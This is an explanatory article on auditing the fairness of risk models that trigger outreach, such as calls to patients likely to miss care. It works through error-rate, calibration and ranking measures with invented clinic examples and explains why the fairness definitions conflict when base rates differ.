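# Fairness audits of risk models that trigger outreach, from health systems to AI services

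## Risk scores, care gaps and outreach

Many health systems use risk models to decide which patients to contact about care they have missed or seem likely to miss. A risk model is a formula, usually fitted to past medical records, that gives each person a score for how likely an event is, such as a missed appointment or a hospital stay within the year. Staff then phone or write to the people with the highest scores. A fairness audit checks whether the model works about equally well for different groups of patients. If the model overlooks a larger share of the people in need in one neighbourhood than in another, staff will unintentionally contact a smaller share of them there.

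### Care gaps and care deferral

A care gap is a recommended visit, test or treatment that a patient has not had when due. Clinics find care gaps by comparing their records with a written standard. NACHC's *Clinical Quality Measures* (2025), a guide from the national association of US community health centres, illustrates this with cervical cancer screening at an imaginary clinic. The standard covers women aged 24 to 64 who had a visit during the year. A woman counts as screened if she had a smear test in the past three years or, from the age of 30, a test for the virus HPV in the past five. The clinic has 7,882 such women and a screening rate of 50 per cent, so its list of care gaps would have about 3,900 names.

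Some of those women have already had a smear test. HL7's *Data Exchange For Quality Measures Implementation Guide*, a technical standard for passing these lists between insurers and clinics, covers both gaps where nobody provided the care and gaps where somebody did but the record never reached the system that draws up the list. In the NACHC example, the second kind was the root of the problem. Staff did not know that they had to enter smear tests from outside doctors in a particular field of the record, and a scanned letter does not count.

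Care deferral means that a patient postpones care that is due, or cannot get it. Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Deferral of Care Prediction*, trace it to patients' own decisions, closed or full services, and cost. Care deferral overlaps with care gaps, but the two are not the same. A patient who never knew a test was due has a care gap but has not deferred care in the ordinary sense, and a patient who puts off a knee operation may not appear on any list of care gaps.

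Estimates of how many people defer care depend a good deal on the question asked. KFF's *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026), which uses a federal health survey, reports that 17 per cent of US adults delayed or went without care because of cost in 2024. *Healthcare Costs Force One in Three Americans to Skip Needed Care* (Maese, 2026) reports about twice that share from a Gallup poll, but Gallup asked about anyone in the household, and only about the past three months. Among people without insurance, the Gallup figure was about six in ten, according to Newsday's *About 1 in 3 Americans skipped medical care in recent months* (2026). Roughly a quarter of all adults told Gallup that a health problem in their household had got worse in the past year after they put off care because of the expense. Deferral is common, especially among uninsured people, which is a large part of why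 health systems want to find it early and worry about whom their methods miss.

### From lists to predictions

For a long time, the usual tool for outreach was a list of patients. *How Do Accountable Care Organizations Deliver Preventive Care Services?* reports how leaders of these organisations (groups of US doctors and hospitals whose pay depends partly on quality and cost) described the process. A data system lists patients with gaps in preventive care, and a quality team or the patient's own practice follows up with them.

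Care-gap lists have two weaknesses. First, they tend to come late, because a rule that looks for missed care can find it only after the patient has missed it. Some rules avoid this by looking ahead to a due date. In HL7's example, a patient's colonoscopy from May 2011 is good for ten years, so a report run in April 2021 can already show the gap that will open in May. Second, even a rule that looks ahead gives everyone with the same due date the same warning, because it doesn't predict who will book the test without a reminder.

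The other weakness of these lists is their length. Outreach, which means contacting a flagged person or someone close to them in order to help, takes staff time, and much of that time produces nothing. At a health centre in Birmingham, Alabama, medical students worked through a list of 361 uninsured women who were overdue for a mammogram, phoning each up to three times to offer a free one. *Improving Engagement With Breast Cancer Screening Through Structured Telephone Outreach* (Cantley, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students reached 110 women and 70 of these accepted a referral, but after sixty days the centre had a record of only three mammograms. The study had no comparison group, and some of the women may have had mammograms later, so it is weak evidence about the value of calling, but it gives a fair idea of how much work goes into each completed test.

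NACHC advises clinics that cannot call everyone to narrow the list by rules of thumb. Its hypothetical clinic starts with women aged 50 to 65 who have no screening on record for five years, patients with several chronic conditions, and patients with a recent emergency visit. These rules amount to a rough, handmade risk score. A model does the same job with more variables and with weights fitted to past data, and it can do so before the visit date. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, found that the 20 per cent of appointments ranked riskiest at a joint-replacement clinic included about 60 per cent of all missed appointments. Staff with time to call one patient in five could therefore expect to reach about 60 per cent of the people who were going to miss their visit by using the model's ranking, compared with about 20 per cent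 by picking names at random.

Such models are now common in US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for the federal health technology office, in which 71 per cent of hospitals had predictive models integrated into their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 87 per cent used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, up from 78 per cent a year earlier.

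### One patient, from record to visit

*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes a National Health Service trust that bought a ready-made model for predicting missed appointments from an American supplier and had it tuned on about a year and a half of local data. Suppose a 44-year-old man has an outpatient appointment in six weeks at an English hospital that works the same way, and he missed two of his last five appointments.

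The model uses the appointment details and attendance history in his records. It has no access to his sex or ethnicity, because the supplier removed such variables after concerns in the United States about bias. The remaining variables are fairly standard. In *Prediction without intervention*, Flagel (2026) reviews fifteen years of research on missed appointments and finds the same predictors recurring, including earlier missed visits, a long wait between booking and appointment, distance, age and type of insurance.

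Health records are worse for the people whom outreach should help. People who rarely see a doctor have less data in their records for a model to use. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared electronic records with patients' own reports of their health. For 78 per cent of the conditions examined, the records were less reliable for patients who had delayed care or struggled with its cost. The share of true cases found by a model of new diabetes cases was also 9.4 percentage points lower among these patients.

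The model computes a score between 0 and 1 from the records. If our patient gets 0.34, this can safely be read as a 34 per cent chance that he stays away only if somebody has checked the scores against what happened. UC Davis Health in California trained a model to predict hospital stays and emergency visits, using equal numbers of patients with and without such an event. Far fewer than half of real patients have one, so the scores ran well above the true rates (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*). Such scores can still rank patients by risk.

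The next step is the flag, the decision to single a person out for some action because their score passes a threshold or ranks high enough. The English trust sorted its scores into low, medium and high bands, and chose the cut-offs partly to keep the number of people in the high band workable. UC Davis set its threshold at 60 because its outreach staff had limited time. So the cut-off for getting a call often depends on staffing, and it could shift if the hospital hired another caller. Staff working from a ranked list start at the top, so the score of the last person they get to is in effect that day's threshold.

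If our patient scores in the high-risk band, a clerk phones to ask whether he plans to come. At UC Davis, care managers and the patient's clinician first judge whether the programme would suit him. Other systems use text messages or chatbots, though in *Chatbot Outreach in Value-Based Preventive Care*, phone calls did more to close care gaps than a rule-based chatbot.

Phone calls to patients whom a model has picked out as likely to miss a visit do seem to reduce missed visits. Flagel cites three randomised trials of such calls, with a median relative risk of 0.61, or about 39 per cent fewer missed visits than among similar patients who weren't called. No trial has yet compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the model and how much from the calls themselves. Flagel's larger complaint is that the scores often don't lead to a call,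 because a hospital scores every appointment and then lets each department respond as it likes, or uses the scores to overbook.

### The four outcomes of a flag

There are four possible outcomes, because the model can be right or wrong both when it flags an appointment and when it doesn't. The table below gives invented counts for 1,000 appointments. Patients miss 150 of them, or 15 per cent, which is in the middle of the 10 to 20 per cent range that Flagel describes as common in this research. The model flags the riskiest 200 and catches 60 per cent of the missed visits, as in the joint-replacement clinic.

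| | Visit missed | Visit kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 110 (false positives) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 740 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here refers only to the flag. A true positive is a flagged patient who does miss the visit, and a false negative is a patient who misses it without a flag. Most of the measures in a fairness audit are fractions taken from a table like this one:

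- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome: 150 / 1,000 = 15 per cent.
- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags: 90 / 150 = 60 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags: 110 / 850 = 12.9 per cent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 90 / 200 = 45 per cent.

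The last two are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they have different denominators. Only about 13 per cent of patients who keep their visits get an unnecessary call, yet more than half of all calls are unnecessary, because far more patients keep their visits than miss them.

Lowering the threshold adds people to the flagged group without removing anyone, so sensitivity and the false positive rate rise or stay the same. Positive predictive value usually falls because the added people have lower scores. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a team with few callers will want most of its calls to be useful, while a team trying to prevent as much deferral as possible will accept more wasted calls.

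If the clerk's call persuades the patient to come, he is counted as having kept the visit, and his flag looks like a false positive even though it worked as intended. Counts that avoid this problem have to come from a period, or a set of patients, in which nobody acted on the scores.

### Subgroup audits

A subgroup audit compares a model's flags, errors and calibration (the match between predicted risk and what happens) across groups of people. In its simplest form, the auditor draws up the table of four outcomes for each group and compares the rates. Gupta and colleagues did this for 114,311 patients at UC Davis. In the quarter of patients from the least healthy neighbourhoods, as ranked by a Californian index of living conditions, the model flagged 46 per cent of those who later had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 27 per cent in the quarter from the healthiest neighbourhoods.

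Health systems mostly commission these audits themselves. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had checked at least some of them for bias and 57 per cent had checked most or all, while 21 per cent of respondents did not know. A special committee for predictive AI or department heads were most often responsible for evaluation. At UC Davis, a team of specialists in population health, equity and information technology met over two years, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that a part-time statistician is enough for the evaluation itself. Audits sometimes have outside funding, as when a charitable foundation paid for Novant Health's care-deferral model and its fairness analysis.

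Section 92.210 of the US federal health regulations bars the health providers it covers from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions on patient care. Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The section does not prescribe a subgroup audit or any other method. Because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, a model like the English trust's, which does not use sex or ethnicity, could fall outside that duty even if it made more errors for one group than another. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

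Auditors usually compare patients by race and ethnicity, sex, age, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) has a typical set: race or ethnicity, age band, gender and type of insurance. The Birmingham calls are a good argument for adding language. The students reached 39 per cent of the English speakers but only 19 per cent of the women who preferred another language, even with interpreters on the line. Among the women they reached, 80 per cent of those who preferred another language accepted the referral, compared with 58 per cent of the English speakers. An audit that checked only who was flagged would have missed these differences, since every woman on the list was due a call.

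AI services now flag their users too, mostly for signs of self-harm or violence. A flag can lead to a helpline message, human review, an alert to a parent or friend (as with ChatGPT's alerts) or a referral to the police. The same table of four outcomes applies, but it is much harder to fill in. Self-harm and violence are far rarer than missed appointments, so false alarms can outnumber true ones many times over even when the false positive rate is low. Companies seldom record their users' race, disability or income, whereas UC Davis lacked race or ethnicity for only about a tenth of its patients. A clinic also eventually learns who missed an appointment, while a company rarely learns what happened to the users it never flagged.

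## Three definitions of fairness between groups

A subgroup audit produces a table of four outcomes for each group. The tables almost always differ, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding which differences are unfair. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven rules that researchers have proposed. Most are related to demographic parity, equalised odds or calibration within groups, and a model can pass one of these and fail the other two.

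### One score, two groups

Suppose a clinic wants to call patients who are likely to miss a recommended check-up. It has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and a model that gives every patient a score of either 0.7 or 0.2. The clinic flags everyone who scores 0.7. If nobody calls, 70 per cent of the high scorers and 20 per cent of the low scorers in each group miss the check-up. The groups differ only in how many patients get each score, with 500 scoring 0.7 in group A and 300 in group B.

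| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss the check-up (base rate) | 450 (45%) | 350 (35%) |
| Flagged (flag rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| True positives | 350 | 210 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| False negatives | 100 | 140 |
| True negatives | 400 | 560 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |

In both groups, 70 per cent of the flags are correct, so a call is equally likely to be useful. But among the patients who are going to miss their check-up, the clinic calls 78 per cent in group A and only 60 per cent in group B.

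### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, means equal flag rates in every group:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

Here P(x | y) is the probability of x among people for whom y is true. The clinic fails this definition because the probability is 50 per cent for one group and 30 per cent for the other.

Demographic parity rests on the moral idea that when a flag brings something of value, such as a call from a nurse, each group should get a share in proportion to its size. This idea is most persuasive when the auditor can't trust the label. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of the field, describes demographic parity as suitable when the label comes from flawed or biased measurement. For example, Group B's base rate might be lower only because its missed check-ups often go unrecorded. Its low flag rate would then reflect the missing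 records, and measures that rely on the label could hide the problem.

However, demographic parity does not restrict which members of a group the clinic flags. The clinic could satisfy it by keeping its list for group A and drawing 500 names from group B at random. About 175 of those 500 people would be on course to miss the check-up, so sensitivity in group B would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, even though the clinic would make 200 more calls there.

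In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn of several abuses of this kind. In one, a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a decision-maker deliberately picks the wrong members of a group, and the poor results then look like evidence against the whole group. The clinic could cause the same problem by accident. A manager who saw that only 35 per cent of the random calls were useful might decide that calling group B was a waste of time.

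Dwork and colleagues themselves propose that people who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances of being flagged. Formally, the difference between two people's chances must not exceed the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity. The random calls break this rule because a patient with a score of 0.7 is certain to get a call in group A but has an even chance in group B. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is justifying the measure of similarity.

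### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity. One of their complaints was that demographic parity rules out even perfect prediction. A model that flagged exactly the patients who were going to miss their check-up would flag 45 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B, and it is hard to see that as discrimination. Equalised odds compares people who have the same outcome:

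P(flag | misses, group A) = P(flag | misses, group B)

P(flag | attends, group A) = P(flag | attends, group B)

The first line means equal sensitivity and the second means equal false positive rates. A perfect model meets both conditions. The clinic's model meets neither, since its sensitivity is 78 per cent in one group against 60 per cent in the other, and its false positive rates are 27 per cent against 14 per cent.

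Equal opportunity relaxes equalised odds by requiring only that true positive rates be equal. Hardt and colleagues had lending in mind, where the positive outcome is repaying the loan, so people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In outreach, the corresponding people are those who will miss care, since they stand to gain from a call. If a flag led to a penalty, people who had done nothing wrong would have the strongest claim to equal treatment, and it would make more sense to equalise the false positive rate.

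The moral idea is that people with the same need should have the same chance of help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* places it among views of fairness as equal care. Babic and Johnson King, cited there, see a first sign of unequal care when the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups. In group A the clinic makes 150 unnecessary calls and misses 100 people, while in group B it makes 90 unnecessary calls and misses 140. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, chose to compare error rates for practical reasons. Their models predict who will drop out of medication treatment for opioid addiction, where a missed patient may lose the chance of early help and a patient flagged by mistake may be monitored unnecessarily.

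Meeting equalised odds can, however, mean calling some low-risk people instead of high-risk ones. Hardt and colleagues' method is to set a different threshold for each group and, where that isn't enough, to decide some cases by lottery. With only two score values, the clinic needs a lottery. Under the best one available, it calls about 411 of the 500 high scorers in group A, and all 300 high scorers plus 70 of the low scorers in group B. Sensitivity is then 64 per cent in both groups and the false positive rate is about 22 per cent. But the clinic doesn't call 89 people in group A with a 70 per cent risk, even though it calls 70 people in group B with a 20 per cent risk. The number of useful calls falls from 560 to 512.

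If the clinic had to satisfy only equal opportunity, it could leave group A's list as it is. To bring group B up to 78 per cent, it would also have to call about 311 of group B's low scorers, and only about 62 of those calls would be useful.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate what each definition would cost a lender. With one threshold for all races, the lender would make 99.3 per cent of the highest possible profit. It would make 92.8 per cent under equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent under equalised odds and 69.8 per cent under demographic parity. They think the lender should bear this cost, because it then has a reason to collect data that predict better for the groups it currently classifies badly.

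Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) raise a more basic objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which is that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ even when the model judges every individual's risk correctly. Hedden makes a similar point with coin flips. Suppose that in one group, half the people have coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time and half have coins that land heads 10 per cent of the time. In the other group, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. Both groups get heads half the time overall. The best possible predictor looks at each person's coin and predicts heads if heads is more likely. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, even though it treats nobody unfairly.

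Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The coin example is convincing, but it assumes that the predictor has all the relevant information about each person's risk, which health records don't provide. When a group's records are sparse, the model can't distinguish the group's high-risk members from its low-risk ones, and low sensitivity may be the first sign of this.

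Equalised odds also depends on a reliable label, because it groups people by their recorded outcome. In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) used it for a model that predicts whether patients will be alive five years after bladder removal. They had no major concern about bias in the survival records, but they advise against error-rate measures where the label may be biased. A recorded missed check-up is less reliable than a recorded death, because some patients have the check-up elsewhere.

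### Calibration within groups

Calibration within groups means that in every group, people given a risk of x per cent have the outcome x per cent of the time. For every score s:

P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B) = s

The clinic's model passes the calibration test, because people who score 0.7 have a 70 per cent risk in both groups and people who score 0.2 have a 20 per cent risk. But it fails equalised odds, which is unavoidable for an imperfect two-value score like this one when base rates differ.

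The moral idea behind calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever has it. A nurse who sees a 0.7 can read it as a 70 per cent risk without asking which group the patient belongs to. Hedden argues that, of the eleven rules, only calibration may be necessary for fairness, since without it the same score would be different evidence for different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hu's objection that a score can't mean the same thing for everyone unless it is perfectly accurate. An imperfect score may be calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white patients, but it won't be calibrated for every possible group those people belong to.

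Corbett-Davies and Goel use a weaker definition that leaves out the final "= s". It requires only that people with the same score have the same risk whatever their group, even if the score is wrong. UC Davis Health's original scores, which were well above the true rates, could meet this definition if the true rate at each score was the same in every group.

A poor score can easily meet even the stricter version. Suppose the clinic loses its detailed records for group B and gives everyone in the group a score of 0.35. The score is calibrated, because 35 per cent of the group do miss the check-up. But nobody in group B reaches 0.7, so the clinic calls none of them, including the 350 who needed a call.

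Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of score to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. As long as white and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still use it to reject creditworthy people in high-risk areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced designers can cause the same problem by leaving out important predictors. In health care, it could arise just because some patients' records are worse, as Zink and colleagues found for people who had delayed care or struggled with its cost. An auditor who checks calibration should therefore also check how well the scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients within each group.

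### Calibration and positive predictive value

In the clinic example, the calibrated model also has equal positive predictive value across groups, but only because every flagged patient has the same score. Suppose a different model gives flagged patients scores of either 0.9 or 0.6. One group has 100 flagged patients at each score, and 150 of its 200 flags (75 per cent) are true. The other group has 20 patients at 0.9 and 180 at 0.6, so 126 of its 200 flags (63 per cent) are true. Positive predictive value differs by 12 percentage points, even though the scores are calibrated and both groups have the same threshold.

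The difference arises because positive predictive value averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) follows the legal scholar Ian Ayres in comparing people exactly at the threshold t:

E(Y | group A, score = t) = E(Y | group B, score = t)

Y is 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else, so each side is the share of people at the threshold who have the outcome. If that share is higher in group B, patients in group B need a higher true risk to get a call, so the clinic in effect holds them to a stricter standard. Few people have a score of exactly t, so an auditor would have to pool patients with scores in a narrow band around t.

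Equal positive predictive value can also hide poor calibration, because it leaves out everyone below the threshold. If 40 per cent of the low scorers in group B actually missed their check-ups, the clinic would overlook 280 people there instead of 140, but positive predictive value would still be 70 per cent in both groups.

### Ranked call lists: AUC and xAUC

Many outreach teams work down a ranked list, so there may be no fixed threshold at which to compare error rates. A common substitute is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

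If ties count as half, the clinic's model has an AUC of 0.75 in group A and 0.73 in group B. These are close even though sensitivity differs by 18 points, because AUC measures ranking only within each group. If the clinic halved every score in group B, to 0.35 and 0.1, the AUC there would still be 0.73, but everyone in group B would rank below the high scorers in group A. Equal AUCs therefore show only that the model ranks people about equally well within each group.

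Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a measure called xAUC that makes the comparison across groups:

xAUC(A, B) = P(score of a random person in A with the outcome > score of a random person in B without it)

xAUC(B, A) swaps the groups. In the clinic example, again with ties as half, the first is 0.82 and the second 0.66. A patient in group B who needs a call is thus less likely to rank above a patient in group A who doesn't need one than the other way round. On a shared list with limited staff time, this affects who gets a call.

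Kallus and Zhou found such gaps in real data. A model of coronary heart disease trained on 4,658 people from the Framingham study had an AUC of 0.768 for both sexes. But it ranked men who later developed the disease above women who didn't 79.5 per cent of the time, and women who developed it above men who didn't only 73.7 per cent of the time. The standard errors were 1.3 and 2 points, so the modest gap is probably not just noise. If higher scores led to more preventive care, women would be at a disadvantage despite the equal AUCs.

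An xAUC gap has the same limitation as a gap in error rates, because in the clinic example it arises entirely from more people in group A being at high risk. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the gap as a wrong requires the moral assumption that randomly chosen people with a given outcome should face similar risks of being misranked, whatever their group. They present xAUC as a way to find possible problems and doubt that adjusting the scores to equalise it is the right response.

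In a study from Ontario, the rankings looked fairer than the probabilities. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, used records of 1.3 million patients to predict who would remain in hospital after they were well enough to leave. They chose measures that don't require a threshold because hospitals use such scores to set priorities. For each measure, they divided the result for a disadvantaged group by that for the comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means equality. The AUC ratios were close to 1 and the xAUC ratios were mostly above 0.9. However, the calibration error ratios often differed from 1 by more than 20 per cent for sex and for residential instability, a neighbourhood measure that reflects factors such as living alone and renting.

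Ghazalbash and colleagues then recalibrated the scores separately for patients from more and less unstable areas. This brought the ratio for sex to 0.975, but the ratios for rural residence and instability were still between 1.21 and 1.36. A ratio of calibration errors also doesn't show whether a group's scores are too high or too low, which a nurse reading them would need to know.

### Leaving the attribute out

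A simpler approach is to leave the protected attribute out of the model. The English trust's supplier left out sex and ethnicity, and the US veterans' health service removed race from its suicide-risk model. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or anti-classification. It restricts only the model's inputs, so it does not guarantee that a model meets any of the three definitions, which concern flags, scores and outcomes.

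This is partly because other inputs often carry the same information. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find disease in chest X-rays. They then froze most of each network and retrained the last part to predict race, sex and age. The frozen layers contained a good deal of information about all three. Networks that encoded more of it also tended to have larger gaps in error rates, though the correlation doesn't prove that they used it to predict disease.

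COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, shows that a model can fail equalised odds without using race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A model that leaves out race also fails demographic parity whenever its other inputs lead to different flag rates, which can easily happen when those inputs differ between groups.

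Leaving out an attribute can make calibration worse. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 per cent of the time. The score did not account for sex, so it overstated the risk for women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Removing an attribute does no harm if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known.

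Members of the public also seem to have doubts about leaving attributes out. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports a study that asked people which rules were appropriate for a child-welfare model, for attributes such as the family's race and the child's age. Equalised odds had the most support, at 66.7 per cent, followed by demographic parity at 43.3 per cent and leaving the attribute out at 41.7 per cent. Some who favoured leaving it out feared using it would reinforce discrimination, while others thought using it could help correct past disparities.

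Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases that show why an auditor can't ignore a score's inputs. In the first, the score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it indicates the person's race. In the second, the score depends only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between races. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. But group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only those three must give both scores the same result. To tell the scores apart, the auditor has to find out what the inputs are and why they predict the outcome.

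## Why the definitions conflict when base rates differ

In the clinic example, 70 per cent of flags are correct in both groups, but the error rates differ. The lottery that equalised the error rates also made flags less reliable in group B. Because 45 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B miss their check-ups, no model that finds some of the people in need and raises some false alarms can make both the error rates and the reliability of flags equal across the groups.

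### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with a formula that links the base rate to three of the measures in an audit. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The number of true positives is N × p × sensitivity.
2. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, where PPV is the positive predictive value. At 70 per cent, that is 0.43 false positives for each true one.
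3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome.

Putting these together, N cancels out:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

The clinic's figures fit the formula:

Group A: (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.778 = 27.3%

Group B: (0.35 / 0.65) × (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.6 = 13.8%

If positive predictive value and sensitivity are equal across the groups, the last two factors are the same, and only the odds of the outcome, p / (1 − p), can differ. The odds are 0.82 in group A and 0.54 in group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 1.52 times group B's. The only exceptions are models with no true positives or no false positives.

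The formula also explains the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to the tool's higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova found both claims correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so with equally reliable labels, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable.

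A clinic can still choose which measure to leave unequal. The table shows one way of making each choice, with group A's figure first.

| Measure left unequal | Calls | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates (current model) | 500 / 300 | 78% / 60% | 27% / 14% | 70% / 70% |
| Sensitivity | 254 / 300 | 39% / 60% | 14% / 14% | 70% / 70% |
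| False positive rate | 386 / 300 | 60% / 60% | 21% / 14% | 70% / 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 411 / 370 | 64% / 64% | 22% / 22% | 70% / 61% |

In the second and third rows, the clinic gets closer to equality just by calling fewer people in group A, which helps nobody in group B. Chouldechova found a similar drawback in the COMPAS data. To equalise false positive rates while keeping labels equally reliable, the tool would have to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thinks letting positive predictive value differ may be best in at least some cases, because even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

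### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

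The second and third conditions are a version of equalised odds for scores. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts with calibration, which means that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 miss their check-up. The sum of their scores therefore equals the number of them who miss it, and the same is true at every other score. Group A's scores add up to 500 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.2 = 450, so 450 of its members miss their check-up. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its mean score equals its base rate.

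Let y be the average score of people who miss their check-up and x the average score of people who attend. Under the other two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

Group A: 0.45y + 0.55x = 0.45

Group B: 0.35y + 0.65x = 0.35

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The clinic's actual averages are y = 0.59 and x = 0.34 in group A, and y = 0.50 and x = 0.27 in group B.

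Neither exception helps a clinic much. A clinic can't predict missed visits perfectly when one can depend on a late bus. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets the conditions in that case, but it is useless for deciding whom to call. In Hedden's coin example, both groups had a base rate of 50 per cent, and the best predictor still had unequal sensitivity. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

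### Demographic parity

Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity, because it makes each group's mean score equal its base rate. A group's flag rate, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, equals its mean score, so the gap in flag rates between the clinic's two groups must average 10 percentage points. The gap is 20 points for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.7, which is half the range, and zero elsewhere. Flag rates can be equal at some thresholds but not at every one.

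As a simple check, auditors can also compare each subgroup's mean score with its base rate. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, a 2026 case study of intensive-care data, made this comparison and added training data chosen to close the difference. Combining the added data with recalibration was generally the most effective way to improve predictions for subgroups.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. A group's flag rate is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate. If both groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, their flag rates differ by:

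Gap in base rates × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the last row of the table, the gap in flag rates is 0.10 × (0.64 − 0.22), or about 4 points, which matches the rates of 41 and 37 per cent. The gap disappears only if the clinic flags people who will miss their check-up no more often than people who will attend. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) give a short proof covering all three pairs of definitions. If base rates differ, and demographic parity and equalised odds must hold at every threshold, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the definitions.

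### Whether approximate fairness is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the base rates are close or the predictions are nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) has a related result, in which the conflict weakens smoothly as the conditions are relaxed. Few clinics would insist on exact equality, so the conflict may matter less in practice, but neither result gives them a practical way to work out how large a gap they have to accept.

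An equation in Smola and Smola's proof does. For a calibrated score:

Gap in base rates × total error = weighted average of the gaps in average scores

The total error is how far the average score falls below 1 among people who miss their check-up, plus how far it is above 0 among people who attend. In group A this is 0.41 + 0.34 = 0.75. With base rates 10 points apart, the gaps in average scores must average 0.075. The actual gaps are 0.09 among people who miss their check-up and 0.07 among people who attend. If the base rates were only 2 points apart, a model with the same total error would have an average gap of 0.015, which few people would worry about.

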